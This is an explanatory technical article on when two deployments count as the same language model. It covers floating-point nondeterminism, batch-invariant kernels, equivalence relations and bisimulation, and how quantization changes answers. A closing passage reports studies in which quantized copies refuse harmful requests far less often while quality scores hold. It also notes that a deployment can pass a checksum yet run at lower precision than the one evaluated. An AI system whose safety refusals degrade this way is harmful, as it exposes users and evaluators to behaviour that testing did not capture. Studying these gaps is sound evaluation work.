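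DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, gave diverging texts on over 90 per cent of the MATH500 problems in BF16 and on 2.2 per cent in FP32. FP16, which has three more binary digits of precision than BF16, was in between on most measures. On competition problems in BF16, the length of the model's answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the configurations, and its accuracy varied by several points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the standard deviation was 211 tokens. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But a longer text also has more places where a token can flip, and more text that can change after an early flip.

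Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, outputs diverged on less than 3.4 per cent of problems, and the model needed 34 per cent less memory than with full FP32.

### Thread timing or server load?

Yuan and colleagues attributed their results to thread timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they may finish in a different order each time. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition changes from run to run. This was a common explanation in 2025, and the Thinking Machines post quotes it from the paper to dispute it.

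Its main argument rests on a simple test. When the same GPU multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit, even though the GPU uses many threads and floating-point numbers. The kernels that a language model normally needs to produce an answer contain no atomic adds, and when they split a sum, they combine the parts in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers. But the set of requests varies. As the number of users changes, so does the batch size, and a different batch size can bring in a kernel that adds numbers in a different order.

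This corrects Yuan and colleagues' explanation but doesn't affect their measurements. The GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size can each change the order of addition, regardless of thread timing. But Thinking Machines goes slightly too far in calling concurrency "completely uninvolved". LMDeploy breaks ties through a race between threads, although this happens after the model has computed its logits, and Cooper and colleagues describe matrix kernels that use atomic adds to combine partial sums.

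To see how much server load affects output, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". If being the same model required producing the same text, this single deployment, with one set of weights, would have counted as 80 models.

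The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request gives the same result whatever the batch size, because the kernel always adds up the request's numbers in the same order. For matrix multiplication, the easiest way to do this is to use one kernel configuration for every shape. Attention is harder, because a long conversation has to be split between cores to keep them busy. Thinking Machines fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so a conversation of 1,000 positions becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests the server is handling.

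With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generating them was slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had done little to optimise the kernels. It also used the approach in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them, and made the two programs' results match bit for bit.

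vLLM has since added a batch-invariant mode, which operators have to turn on. An early version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for this mode, listed only NVIDIA's H and B series of GPUs. vLLM now supports it on older NVIDIA GPUs back to the A100's generation, on AMD's Instinct GPUs and on Intel's, and there is a version for Huawei's Ascend chips that vLLM users have to build with a special library.

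Batch-invariant mode has not always worked as intended. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the initial vLLM code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines, though they had not tested the model for which the code's developers claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a post on the engineer's blog monishver11, describes a test that compares ordinary decoding with a faster method in which the model checks four tokens at a time. Both methods should produce the same text in batch-invariant mode, and they did on most hardware, but the test occasionally failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs.

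Cooper and colleagues describe another approach, LLM-42, which generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks it against a slower computation with a fixed order, and goes back to correct any token that differs. It runs these checks only for requests that need repeatable answers.

### A single pass is enough

Rounding errors have more chances to matter in long texts, but they can also affect a model that writes no text. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, which assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a text. They tested the 158 that did clearly better than guessing, changing one serving setting at a time. In FP32, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved the probabilities by less than 0.00001. In BF16, it moved a prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage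 points.

That is an extreme case, and most labels survived the change to BF16. Kasa and colleagues explain why by proving that a label can change only if the amount of probability that moves is at least half the gap between the classifier's first and second choices. If the first choice has 55 per cent and the second 45, at least five points have to move, because each point that moves from the first to the second narrows the gap by two. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the model is stable. For instance, a content filter that blocks every text scoring above 90 per cent may treat the same text differently in two batches even though the text's most likely label never changes.

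The same experiments show that other effects are easily mistaken for rounding. Padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length, changed about one label in five in the classifiers based on GPT-2, far more than batch size did. These classifiers put padding on the left and numbered positions from the start of the padded text, so more padding gave every real word a different position number. This changed the input, so the labels would have changed even with exact arithmetic. Numbering only the real words removed the effect. Cooper and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama 3.2, whose chat template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of problems seemed to show a difference between GPUs, until they held the date constant.

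### Repeatable, independent and identical

A deployment is repeatable if it always gives the same answers to the same batch of requests. A user's answer is independent of other people's requests if it also stays the same whatever they ask. Neither property guarantees that another machine would give the same answer.

Two batch-invariant machines can still give different outputs, because batch invariance only requires each machine to stick to one order of addition. In the toy sum, suppose one machine always computes (256 + 1) + 1 and another always computes 256 + (1 + 1). The first returns 256 and the second returns 258, on every run and in every batch. Thinking Machines likewise notes that its own tests may produce a different value on a different GPU or version of PyTorch.

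The output for one request can also depend on the content of the other requests in its batch, not just their number. Kasa and colleagues found that in floating-point arithmetic, swapping the other texts in a batch of fixed shape didn't change a single bit of the output. But some 8-bit methods choose one rounding scale for the whole batch, so an unusual text from one user alters the rounding for every text in the batch. With 256 texts in a batch, swapping the others changed about 3.7 per cent of the labels from the most sensitive type of classifier.

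To get agreement across machines, Cooper and colleagues had to make the machines add numbers in the same order. Their system, ReproFuse, replaces the kernels that multiply by the weight matrices. It uses no automatic tuning and splits each sum by a rule that depends only on the shape of the matrices. It also gives up the tensor cores, the H100's main advantage in speed, and uses simpler instructions whose results the IEEE 754 standard specifies to the last bit.

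| | Same batch again | Different batch size | Different GPU type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernels | same | can differ | can differ |
| Batch-invariant kernels | same | same | can differ |
| ReproFuse's matrix kernels | same | same in tests up to 64 requests | same on the three types tested |

ReproFuse does not change the attention kernels, so a complete model running on it still does not produce identical results on every GPU. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap in score between the top two tokens. Between runs on the same GPU, this gap was identical to the last bit at all 10 million positions they compared. Between the A100 and the L40S it matched at 98.4 per cent of positions, but against the H100 it matched at only 9.6 per cent. The differences were so small that only one problem in the experiment produced a different text, and its final answer was the same.

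All three of these GPUs come from NVIDIA. Cooper and colleagues call bit-for-bit agreement between outputs from different manufacturers' chips an open problem, because both the chips and the software differ. Deployments A and B run on chips from different manufacturers, so their texts could still differ even if B's operator went back to the original 16-bit weights and both operators turned on a batch-invariant mode.

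## How classes of equivalent implementations can be defined

Bit-for-bit agreement is stricter than most users of a model need, and weaker equivalence relations are available. Some compare the functions that two programs compute, others compare the texts or probabilities they produce, and the weakest compares only the decisions people make based on a test score.

For a prompt *x*, z_A(x) is the logits that deployment A's chips actually produce, and f_A(x) is the logits that exact arithmetic would give. g_A(x) is the text A produces under greedy decoding, and P_A(y, x) is the probability that A answers *x* with the text *y*. s_A is A's expected score on a benchmark, meaning its average over many runs. TV(x) is the total variation distance between the two deployments' answers to *x*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, such as "the answer names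 Darwin".

| Relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | z_A(x) = z_B(x) for every *x* | B copies A's weights, engine, settings and chips, and both add numbers in one fixed order |
| Same function | f_A(x) = f_B(x) for every *x* | B goes back to the 16-bit weights but keeps its own chips and its own (correct) engine |
| Same greedy text | g_A(x) = g_B(x) for every *x* | B's logits are always exactly twice A's |
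| Same output distribution | P_A(y, x) = P_B(y, x) for every *x* and *y* | B's logits are always exactly 5 higher than A's |
| Distributions within a tolerance | TV(x) ≤ ε for every *x* | No event is more than 2 points likelier from one than from the other (ε = 0.02) |
| Scores within a tolerance | −t ≤ s_A − s_B ≤ t | A scores 78 and B scores 77 (t = 2) |
| Same decision | s_A ≥ c exactly when s_B ≥ c | A scores 78 and B scores 95, with a pass mark *c* of 75 |

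### Which relations imply which

Two deployments that always compute bit-identical logits produce the same greedy text if they break ties in the same way, and the same output distribution if they use the same sampling settings. Their networks may still define different functions in exact arithmetic. For example, one network could contain an extra hidden unit whose contribution is always too small to survive rounding.

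*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) uses "implementation equivalence" to mean that two programs realize the same mathematical function. In exact arithmetic, such programs would be guaranteed to produce the same probabilities and, with the same settings, the same texts. Neither is guaranteed on real chips, because two correct engines can add numbers in different orders and get results that are not identical bit for bit.

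In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) define two deployments as equivalent if both give each possible answer the same probability, for every prompt that can occur in the user's task. They criticise audits that use greedy decoding, because these check only which token is most likely at each step, while many users sample. Such an audit would miss the doubled logits in the table. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, doubling raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, as halving the temperature does, but greedy decoding picks "all" either way.

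Two implementations with the same output distribution produce the same greedy text, except where two tokens tie for the highest probability. They can still compute different functions from input to logits, because adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

A tolerance on distributions also limits the difference in scores. The correct answers to a question make up an event, so if TV(x) is at most 0.02 on every question, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most two percentage points, and so does the expected score. Similar scores do not imply similar distributions, however. A could correctly answer only the first half of a benchmark and B only the second half, and both would score 50.

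Close scores don't guarantee the same decision. With a pass mark of 75, scores of 75.5 and 74.5 are one point apart but lead to opposite decisions, while 76 and 99 lead to the same one. Only equal expected scores guarantee the same decision whatever the pass mark.

B's operator rounded the weights, so A and B are almost certainly not equivalent under any relation that requires exact equality of bits, functions, texts or probabilities. They could still be equivalent under the two relations that allow a tolerance or the one that compares decisions.

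### What makes a class

People who call many deployments "one model" usually have in mind a class, a group whose members all count as the same and that does not overlap with any other such group. A relation divides things into such classes only if it is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

Reflexivity means that every deployment counts as the same model as itself. If a definition required identical text, the deployment of Qwen3-235B that gave 80 different completions to one prompt would not meet this condition. The notation g_A(x) works only if there is a single greedy text. If the text depends on how busy the server is, a definition has to compare how often each text appears.

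Symmetry means that if A counts as the same as B, then B counts as the same as A. Engineers often compare numbers with `isclose`, a function in the Python library NumPy, but this function is not symmetric. It uses *b* as the reference value and accepts *a* as close to *b* if their difference is at most a fixed allowance plus a percentage of *b*. With a fixed allowance of zero and a percentage of 2%, it accepts 98 as close to 100 but rejects 100 as close to 98.

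Transitivity means that if A counts as the same as B, and B as the same as C, then A counts as the same as C. It keeps different groups from overlapping. Suppose the group of everything equivalent to A and the group of everything equivalent to C both contain B. Then A is equivalent to B and B to C, so A is equivalent to C. By the same reasoning, anything equivalent to A is equivalent to C and vice versa, so the two groups are the same.

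Sameness within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose two deployments count as the same model if their scores differ by at most 2 points, and A scores 70.0, B scores 71.5 and a third deployment, C, scores 73.0. A and B count as the same model, and so do B and C, but A and C do not, because their scores differ by 3 points. Any way of sorting the three into classes therefore contradicts the rule for at least one pair.

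Small differences can add up to a large one over a longer chain of systems. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each system differs from its neighbour by 1/*n* in the probability of one step, but the first never takes that step and the last always does. With *n* = 100, the probability of refusing a certain request could rise from 0 to 100% across a row of 101 deployments, with each differing from the next by only one percentage point.

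Being within a fixed tolerance above zero usually isn't an equivalence relation, because differences can add up. If A is within 2 points of B and B is within 2 points of C, A is only guaranteed to be within 4 points of C. This follows from the triangle inequality, which holds for any pseudometric. *Distribution-based bisimulation for labelled Markov processes* (2017) defines a pseudometric as a distance that is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero between a thing and itself. Different things may also be at distance zero. Being at distance zero is always an equivalence relation, because zero plus zero is still zero.

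Deployments at distance zero from each other form a class, so the classes depend on what the distance measures. Gao and colleagues turn each answer into a list of features and compare the average features of two deployments. If the only feature is whether the answer is correct, two deployments that are right equally often on each prompt are at distance zero, even if they never write the same sentence. If the features include every possible string of tokens, two deployments are at distance zero only if they have the same output distribution.

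### Three ways to repair a tolerance

An evaluator can compare every implementation with a single reference. If B is the reference, A and C both count as the model because each is within the 2-point tolerance of B, although they are 3 points apart. In general, two implementations that count as the model can differ by up to twice the tolerance. If A is the reference, C no longer counts. This method defines a neighbourhood around the reference but does not divide implementations into classes, since B belongs to the neighbourhoods of both A and C.

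Comparing each implementation with a single reference is often good enough. Deciding whether B may use A's published score takes only one comparison, so differences cannot build up along a chain. An asymmetric rule like NumPy's does no harm, because everyone knows which value is the reference. Problems arise when two organisations choose different references, or when someone infers that two implementations are interchangeable because both are close to the same reference.

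Rounding the scores into bins does produce classes. With bins that start at 70, 72 and 74, A and B fall into one bin and C into the next. But close scores can land on opposite sides of an edge, so 71.9 and 72.1 count as different even though 70.0 and 71.9 count as the same. The edges are also arbitrary. If the bins start at 69, 71 and 73 instead, A, B and C fall into separate bins.

Spork and colleagues found the same arbitrariness in a more general setting. There may be no single largest transitive relation that joins only systems within the tolerance of each other. If A and C are each within the tolerance of B but not of each other, one could group A with B, or B with C, but not both, and neither choice is better. Spork and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some valid grouping puts two given systems together is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A pass mark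 divides the scores into only two bins, but its boundary is not arbitrary, because the decision changes there.

A third repair is to fix a list of prompts and count deployments as equivalent if they give exactly the same answers to all of them. This is an equivalence relation if each deployment always gives the same answer to each listed prompt, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't cover other prompts, so it would put the toy network with the hidden bump in the same class as the original if the list left out the bump. It is also strict about the listed prompts, because one changed answer moves a deployment into another class. With 198 questions of four options each, there are about 10¹¹⁹ possible answer sheets, and each is its own class. Comparing the texts instead of the chosen options would allow far more classes.

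Zhan and colleagues use a tolerance to find what might be equivalent, but not to decide whether it is. Their program, Emerge, sorts the operations of two implementations into classes. It works from their computation graphs, which list every operation and show where its inputs come from. Emerge begins with the inputs and weights. If one engine stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, Emerge finds the swap and puts the two versions in one class. Operations of the same kind with equivalent inputs then join the same class automatically.

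When two operations have different names but produce values within about 1 per cent of each other, Emerge looks for a general rule that would make them equal. It merges them only after validating the rule with an automatic solver or, for kernels whose inner workings it can't analyse, with random tests, which provide evidence but not proof. Validation matters because class membership is transitive, so one wrong merge would spread to everything computed from it. The implementations count as equivalent if their final outputs end up in the same class.

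### How small differences grow with length

A tolerance on single tokens differs from a tolerance on whole answers. The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's two probabilities. Suppose A gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and B gives them 0.42, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.08. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.02.

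Now let the distance be at most *d* after every possible text. A bound for outputs of *L* tokens follows from a thought experiment in which A and B share their random numbers and choose the same token whenever they can:

1. In the example, the smaller of the two probabilities for each word add up to 0.42 + 0.33 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.98. The two can therefore choose the same word 98 per cent of the time, which is 1 − *d*.
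2. As long as their texts agree, both deployments are continuing the same text, so the next tokens also agree with a chance of at least 1 − *d*. All *L* tokens agree with a chance of at least (1 − *d*)^*L*.
3. If the texts are identical, anything true of one is true of the other. So the probability of any event can differ by at most the chance that the texts are not identical, which is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*L*.

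Sharing random numbers changes neither deployment's own probabilities, so the bound also holds for deployments that have nothing to do with each other.

| Limit per token (*d*) | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for a wide class of random processes. They also explain that if a fair coin decides which of two systems produces an output, an observer's best possible guess about the source is right with probability one half plus half the distance. With *d* = 0.0001, nobody could guess correctly more than 51 per cent of the time from a single text of 200 tokens, or 82 per cent from one of 10,000.

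These are upper bounds, and the true differences may be far smaller. Bian and Abate show that the bound is exact in one kind of case. Suppose A never writes a certain word, and B writes it with a probability of 0.0001 at each step. After 10,000 tokens, 63 per cent of B's texts contain the word and none of A's do. Suppose instead that every token is one of two words, and A chooses each half the time while B chooses one of them 50.01 per cent of the time. The limit per token is again 0.0001, but the distance between the distributions of whole texts is only about 0.8 per cent at 10,000 tokens, because the bias is small compared with the ordinary variation between texts.

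*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several bounds for this reason. One is the simpler *L* × *d*, capped at 1, which is never below 1 − (1 − *d*)^*L*. Another grows only with the square root of the length and uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the text made of two words, the square-root bound is 1 per cent, close to the true figure.

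### How large is the difference at one token?

The best measurements come from reinforcement learning that uses one engine to generate answers and another for training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two such engines gave the same tokens with the same weights. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the gaps clustered tightly around zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. For a mixture-of-experts model, most gaps were also tiny, but a few were very large, and these grew with the number of layers in which the engines sent a token to different experts.

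Yu and colleagues measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a token's probability. The typical gap on this scale hardly depended on how confident the model was, but in ordinary probabilities it depends a great deal. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds raises a token's probability from 50 per cent to 52.5, but from 99.9 per cent only to 99.91. A single limit *d* for all tokens therefore has to be wide enough for the few places where the model is uncertain, which makes it far too loose everywhere else.

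*LongCat-Next* (2026) gives figures for sequences that went wrong in training. The two engines' probabilities for most tokens differed by about 0.001, but a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in the engine that generated the text and only about 0.01 in the training engine. A gap of 0.39 means that *d* is at least 0.39, so the bound exceeds 99 per cent after ten tokens and, though still true, is useless.

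An average can replace the maximum. If someone averages the distance at each position over the texts that A itself writes, the distributions of whole texts differ by at most the sum of those averages. If the average is 0.001 per token, the distributions of 200-token texts differ by at most 20 per cent. A low average does not rule out a rare, severe difference. Li and colleagues prove this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence with two systems that agree everywhere except after one text. As that text becomes rarer, the average approaches zero, but the difference after it stays the same size.

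*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes stricter limits for early tokens than for late ones, because an early change affects everything after it.

### Observational equivalence and bisimulation

Computer scientists call two programs observationally equivalent if nobody can tell them apart just by using them. A stricter relation, bisimulation, goes back to David Park and Robin Milner in the 1980s. As *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) explains, a bisimulation pairs the states of two systems so that each can match the other's steps and produce the same outputs. In the version for random processes, paired states must also have equal probabilities of moving into each class of states.

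Bian and Abate illustrate the difference with two machines that each print "aab" half the time and "aac" the other half. One tosses a coin to pick the last letter after printing the second letter, while the other tosses it after printing the first. Their printouts are indistinguishable, but no bisimulation pairs the machines, because after two letters the first machine can still print either "b" or "c", while the second can print only the letter already picked.

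If the probabilities of a deployment's next token depended only on the text so far, two deployments that gave every whole text the same probability would also give every next token the same probability. But real services can have hidden states, so this can fail. Suppose an operator randomly assigns each new conversation to one of two slightly different copies of a model and keeps it there. Some single model would produce exactly the same mix of conversations. But a user of the two-copy service who regenerated the same reply many times would see the habits of only one copy, and could notice this.

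An arbitrarily small change to one probability can destroy an exact bisimulation, so there are also approximate versions. According to *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024), approximate bisimulation dates from 2007 and at first allowed a limited distance between the outputs of two systems. For random processes, *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) uses a definition that allows probabilities to differ by a tolerance ε. Whenever one system moves into some set of states with probability *p*, the other must move into matching states with probability at least *p* − ε. With ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

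The definition applies to language models if the text so far is treated as the state and each new token as a step. If the next-token distributions of A and B differ by at most *d* after every text, then pairing each text in A with the same text in B satisfies the definition with ε = *d*, and Bian and Abate's theorem gives the length bound. Approximate bisimulation shares a defect with tolerances on test scores. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) points out that such a relation is not always transitive and so not always an equivalence relation.

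The analogy is weaker where the theory relies on numerical outputs. Heating a room to 20.1 degrees instead of 20.0 gives nearly the same result, but a one-letter difference in text can change the meaning, as with "take now" and "take not". Control engineers can also work with incrementally stable systems, in which paths that start apart converge, so small early errors die out. Text sampling has no comparable mechanism for bringing two outputs back together once they differ. They may well still reach the same final answer, which is why scores usually differ less than texts do, but no general theorem guarantees this.

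Approximate bisimulations are also hard to compute. The method that Bian and Abate cite for finding them takes a number of steps proportional to the seventh power of the number of states. If each of the 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens is a state, that would be about 10³⁵⁰ steps. The method also requires every probability as input, which a customer doesn't have, and it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, whereas those of an ordinary deployment vary slightly with the load on the server.

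### What a definition has to state

A usable definition of equivalence specifies a reference, the inputs, a distance, a tolerance and a purpose. Glukhov likewise asks for the relation, the range of inputs and the tolerance. Many working standards leave most of these unspecified. The policy in vLLM's *Supported Models*, as reproduced in a fork of the engine, is to judge contributed implementations mainly on whether their output is sensible, not on strict consistency with other implementations. This is reasonable for accepting volunteers' code, but it doesn't justify assuming that a benchmark score from one engine holds for another.

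The reference must be a particular deployment at a particular time, or a published file together with the software that runs it, since "the original model" could mean either. The inputs include the system prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum answer length as well as the user's prompts. A definition should also state whether the tolerance applies to every input or only to the average across inputs.

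The choice of distance measure can matter more than the size of the tolerance. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with two variants. The first behaves almost like the original, while in the second the probability of a crucial step falls from 1/2 to 1/21. Under an older method, which allows a fixed absolute difference between transition rates, any tolerance that accepts the first variant also accepts the second. Safety tests have the same problem with rare events. If deployment A gives a dangerous answer to 0.1 per cent of requests and deployment B to 1.1 per cent, they differ by only one percentage point, but B gives dangerous answers eleven times as often.

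The right distance and tolerance depend on the purpose of the definition. Suppose an evaluator has measured how often A gives dangerous answers and wants to apply the result to B. The evaluator might count B as the same model as A if B's average probability of a dangerous answer is at most 0.05 percentage points higher than A's was on the day of the test. Both averages would be taken over the prompts in the test, with the same system prompt, at temperature 1 and with answers of up to 500 tokens. By this definition, B could word every reply differently from A and still be the same model, but a researcher who wants to reproduce A's transcripts word for word would count it as a different one.

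## Whether a lower-precision copy is the same model

Deployment B's operator quantized the model, meaning it rounded the stored weights to save memory. Unlike adding numbers in a different order, this rounding would make B differ from A even in exact arithmetic.

### Four weights on a 4-bit grid

Four bits can store any whole number from 0 to 15. The simplest method of quantization takes a group of weights and assigns these 16 numbers to evenly spaced values from the smallest weight to the largest. For the weights 0.80, 0.23, −0.14 and −0.70, the range is 1.5, so the spacing, called the group's scale, is 1.5/15 = 0.1. The software subtracts the smallest weight from each weight, divides by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. To use a weight later, it multiplies the whole number by the scale and adds the smallest weight back.

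| Original weight | Place on the grid | Whole number stored | Weight recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| −0.14 | 5.6 | 6 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| −0.70 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |

Multiplying the weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1 and adding the products gives 0.80 + 0.46 − 0.42 − 0.70 = 0.14 for the original weights and 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.70 = 0.20 for the recovered ones. With the inputs 1, 4, 3 and 1, both give 0.60, because the two errors cancel. A quantized copy can therefore match the original exactly on one set of inputs and differ widely from it on another.

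With 8 bits there are 255 steps instead of 15, and the largest possible error in this group falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. At 4 bits, if the first weight were 8.0 instead of 0.80, the scale would grow to 0.58 and 0.23 would be restored as 0.46. Smaller groups mean that one unusually large weight affects fewer others, but each group needs its own scale and minimum. If these take 16 bits each, a 4-bit format with groups of 64 uses 4.5 bits per weight.

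### What gets rounded, and when

An operator can also round the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each prompt. Chips can use their faster low-precision circuits only if both weights and activations are in a low-precision format. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few can be 100 times larger than the average. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 for 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

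The third thing that can be rounded is the cache in which an engine keeps its results for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracks whether a model switches from refusing individual prompts to complying with them when only the cache is in low precision. Rounding the cache doesn't change the weight file, so a deployment can pass a checksum and still run at lower precision than the one an evaluator tested.

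Most quantization happens after training. Rounding each weight to the nearest value the lower precision allows requires only the weights. Two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample inputs through the model to decide which errors matter most, so their results depend on the sample. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) measured this effect in image classifiers. The 8-bit copies that kept their accuracy gave a different answer from the original on 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of images, and two copies made with different samples of 256 inputs disagreed with each other about as often, so "the 8-bit copy" of a model can refer to several copies that behave differently.

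The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that work well once rounded.

### Level scores and changed answers

The argument that quantization is harmless rests largely on benchmark averages. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion weights). On a standard collection of academic benchmarks, 8-bit copies kept 99.75 per cent of the original's average score and copies with 4-bit weights kept 99.36 per cent. Kurtić and colleagues call the 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, "essentially lossless". The 4-bit copy of the largest model ran on four GPUs instead of 16, which is why operators want it.

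ROUGE-L measures the similarity of two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Identical texts score 1. Under greedy decoding, the two larger models and their quantized copies had an average score of 0.56, and the smallest model and its copies had 0.46. These numbers lack a baseline, since two full-precision deployments on different GPUs often write different texts too. But they show that a model and its quantized copy can have similar benchmark scores and still write very different texts.

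Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) supplied a baseline in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They used 31,275 public questions to test Clef, a model from the internet company Cloudflare. Clef has 27 billion weights and picks one option from a fixed list. The table compares four quantized copies with the 16-bit original. Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are formats of the engine llama.cpp, and NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format.

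| Copy | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Accuracy registers only the difference between the third and fourth columns. For Q4_K_M, that difference is six questions, or 0.02 percentage points, although one answer in 31 changed. The last kind of change, from one wrong answer to another, can't affect accuracy at all. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, give an example from a model that generates text by a different method. Asked which trait a boy had most likely inherited, the 16-bit versions chose his intelligence and the 8-bit version chose the scar on his cheek.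 (The right answer was his height.)

The counts in the table reflect a change of engine as well as quantization. Moving the 16-bit original to another engine alone changed 155 or 156 of Clef's answers, depending on the engine. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore compared copies within one engine on a subset of 2,400 questions. Restarting llama.cpp changed none of these answers, while 8-bit quantization changed 25 and 4-bit quantization changed 84. Switching the original from Hugging Face's library to llama.cpp changed 16, which is too close to 25 to show that the two effects differ in size. So 8-bit quantization may change this model's answers little more than switching engines does, but 4-bit quantization clearly changes more.

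The changes roughly cancel in their effect on accuracy because most occur in close decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for systems that judge which of two answers is better. Let *m* be the preferred answer's lead and σ the typical size of the error that quantization adds to it. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a reversal is 2.3 per cent when *m* is twice σ, 16 per cent when they are equal, and close to 50 per cent when *m* is near zero. In the tests, at least 89 per cent of reversals involved leads smaller than 2σ. When the lead is very small, the model is often right only about half the time, so a reversal is nearly as likely to correct a mistake as to create one. Quantizing one judge with 7 billion weights to 4 bits changed 6.37 per cent of its decisions. It corrected 96 decisions and made 94 wrong, which raised accuracy by 0.07 percentage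 points.

Kurtić and colleagues call a lower-precision copy "lossless" when its average scores match the original's within measurement error. In computing, the word usually means that every bit of the original can be restored, and a model's original weights can't be recovered from the rounded ones. Matching average scores within a tolerance is one of the weakest relations an evaluator could choose. It justifies reusing an average score for the copy, but it doesn't show that the copy will give a particular user the same answer as the original.

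Averages over many benchmarks can also hide large losses on one kind of task. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models with five quantization methods on 9,700 examples, most of them with very long inputs. The 8-bit methods lost less than 1 per cent on average. The three 4-bit methods lost between 1.8 and 6.9 per cent, and the losses grew with input length. With the worst of the three, BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 per cent on a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 per cent. Kurtić and colleagues had found that quantized models kept at least 98 per cent of their score on a related English test, but they used other methods and their average included much shorter inputs.

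### Refusals

A lower-precision copy of a chat model can keep its abilities but refuse fewer of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, a measure of text quality rose or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with the AWQ or GPTQ methods. None of the nine used Q4_K_M or a format with more bits.

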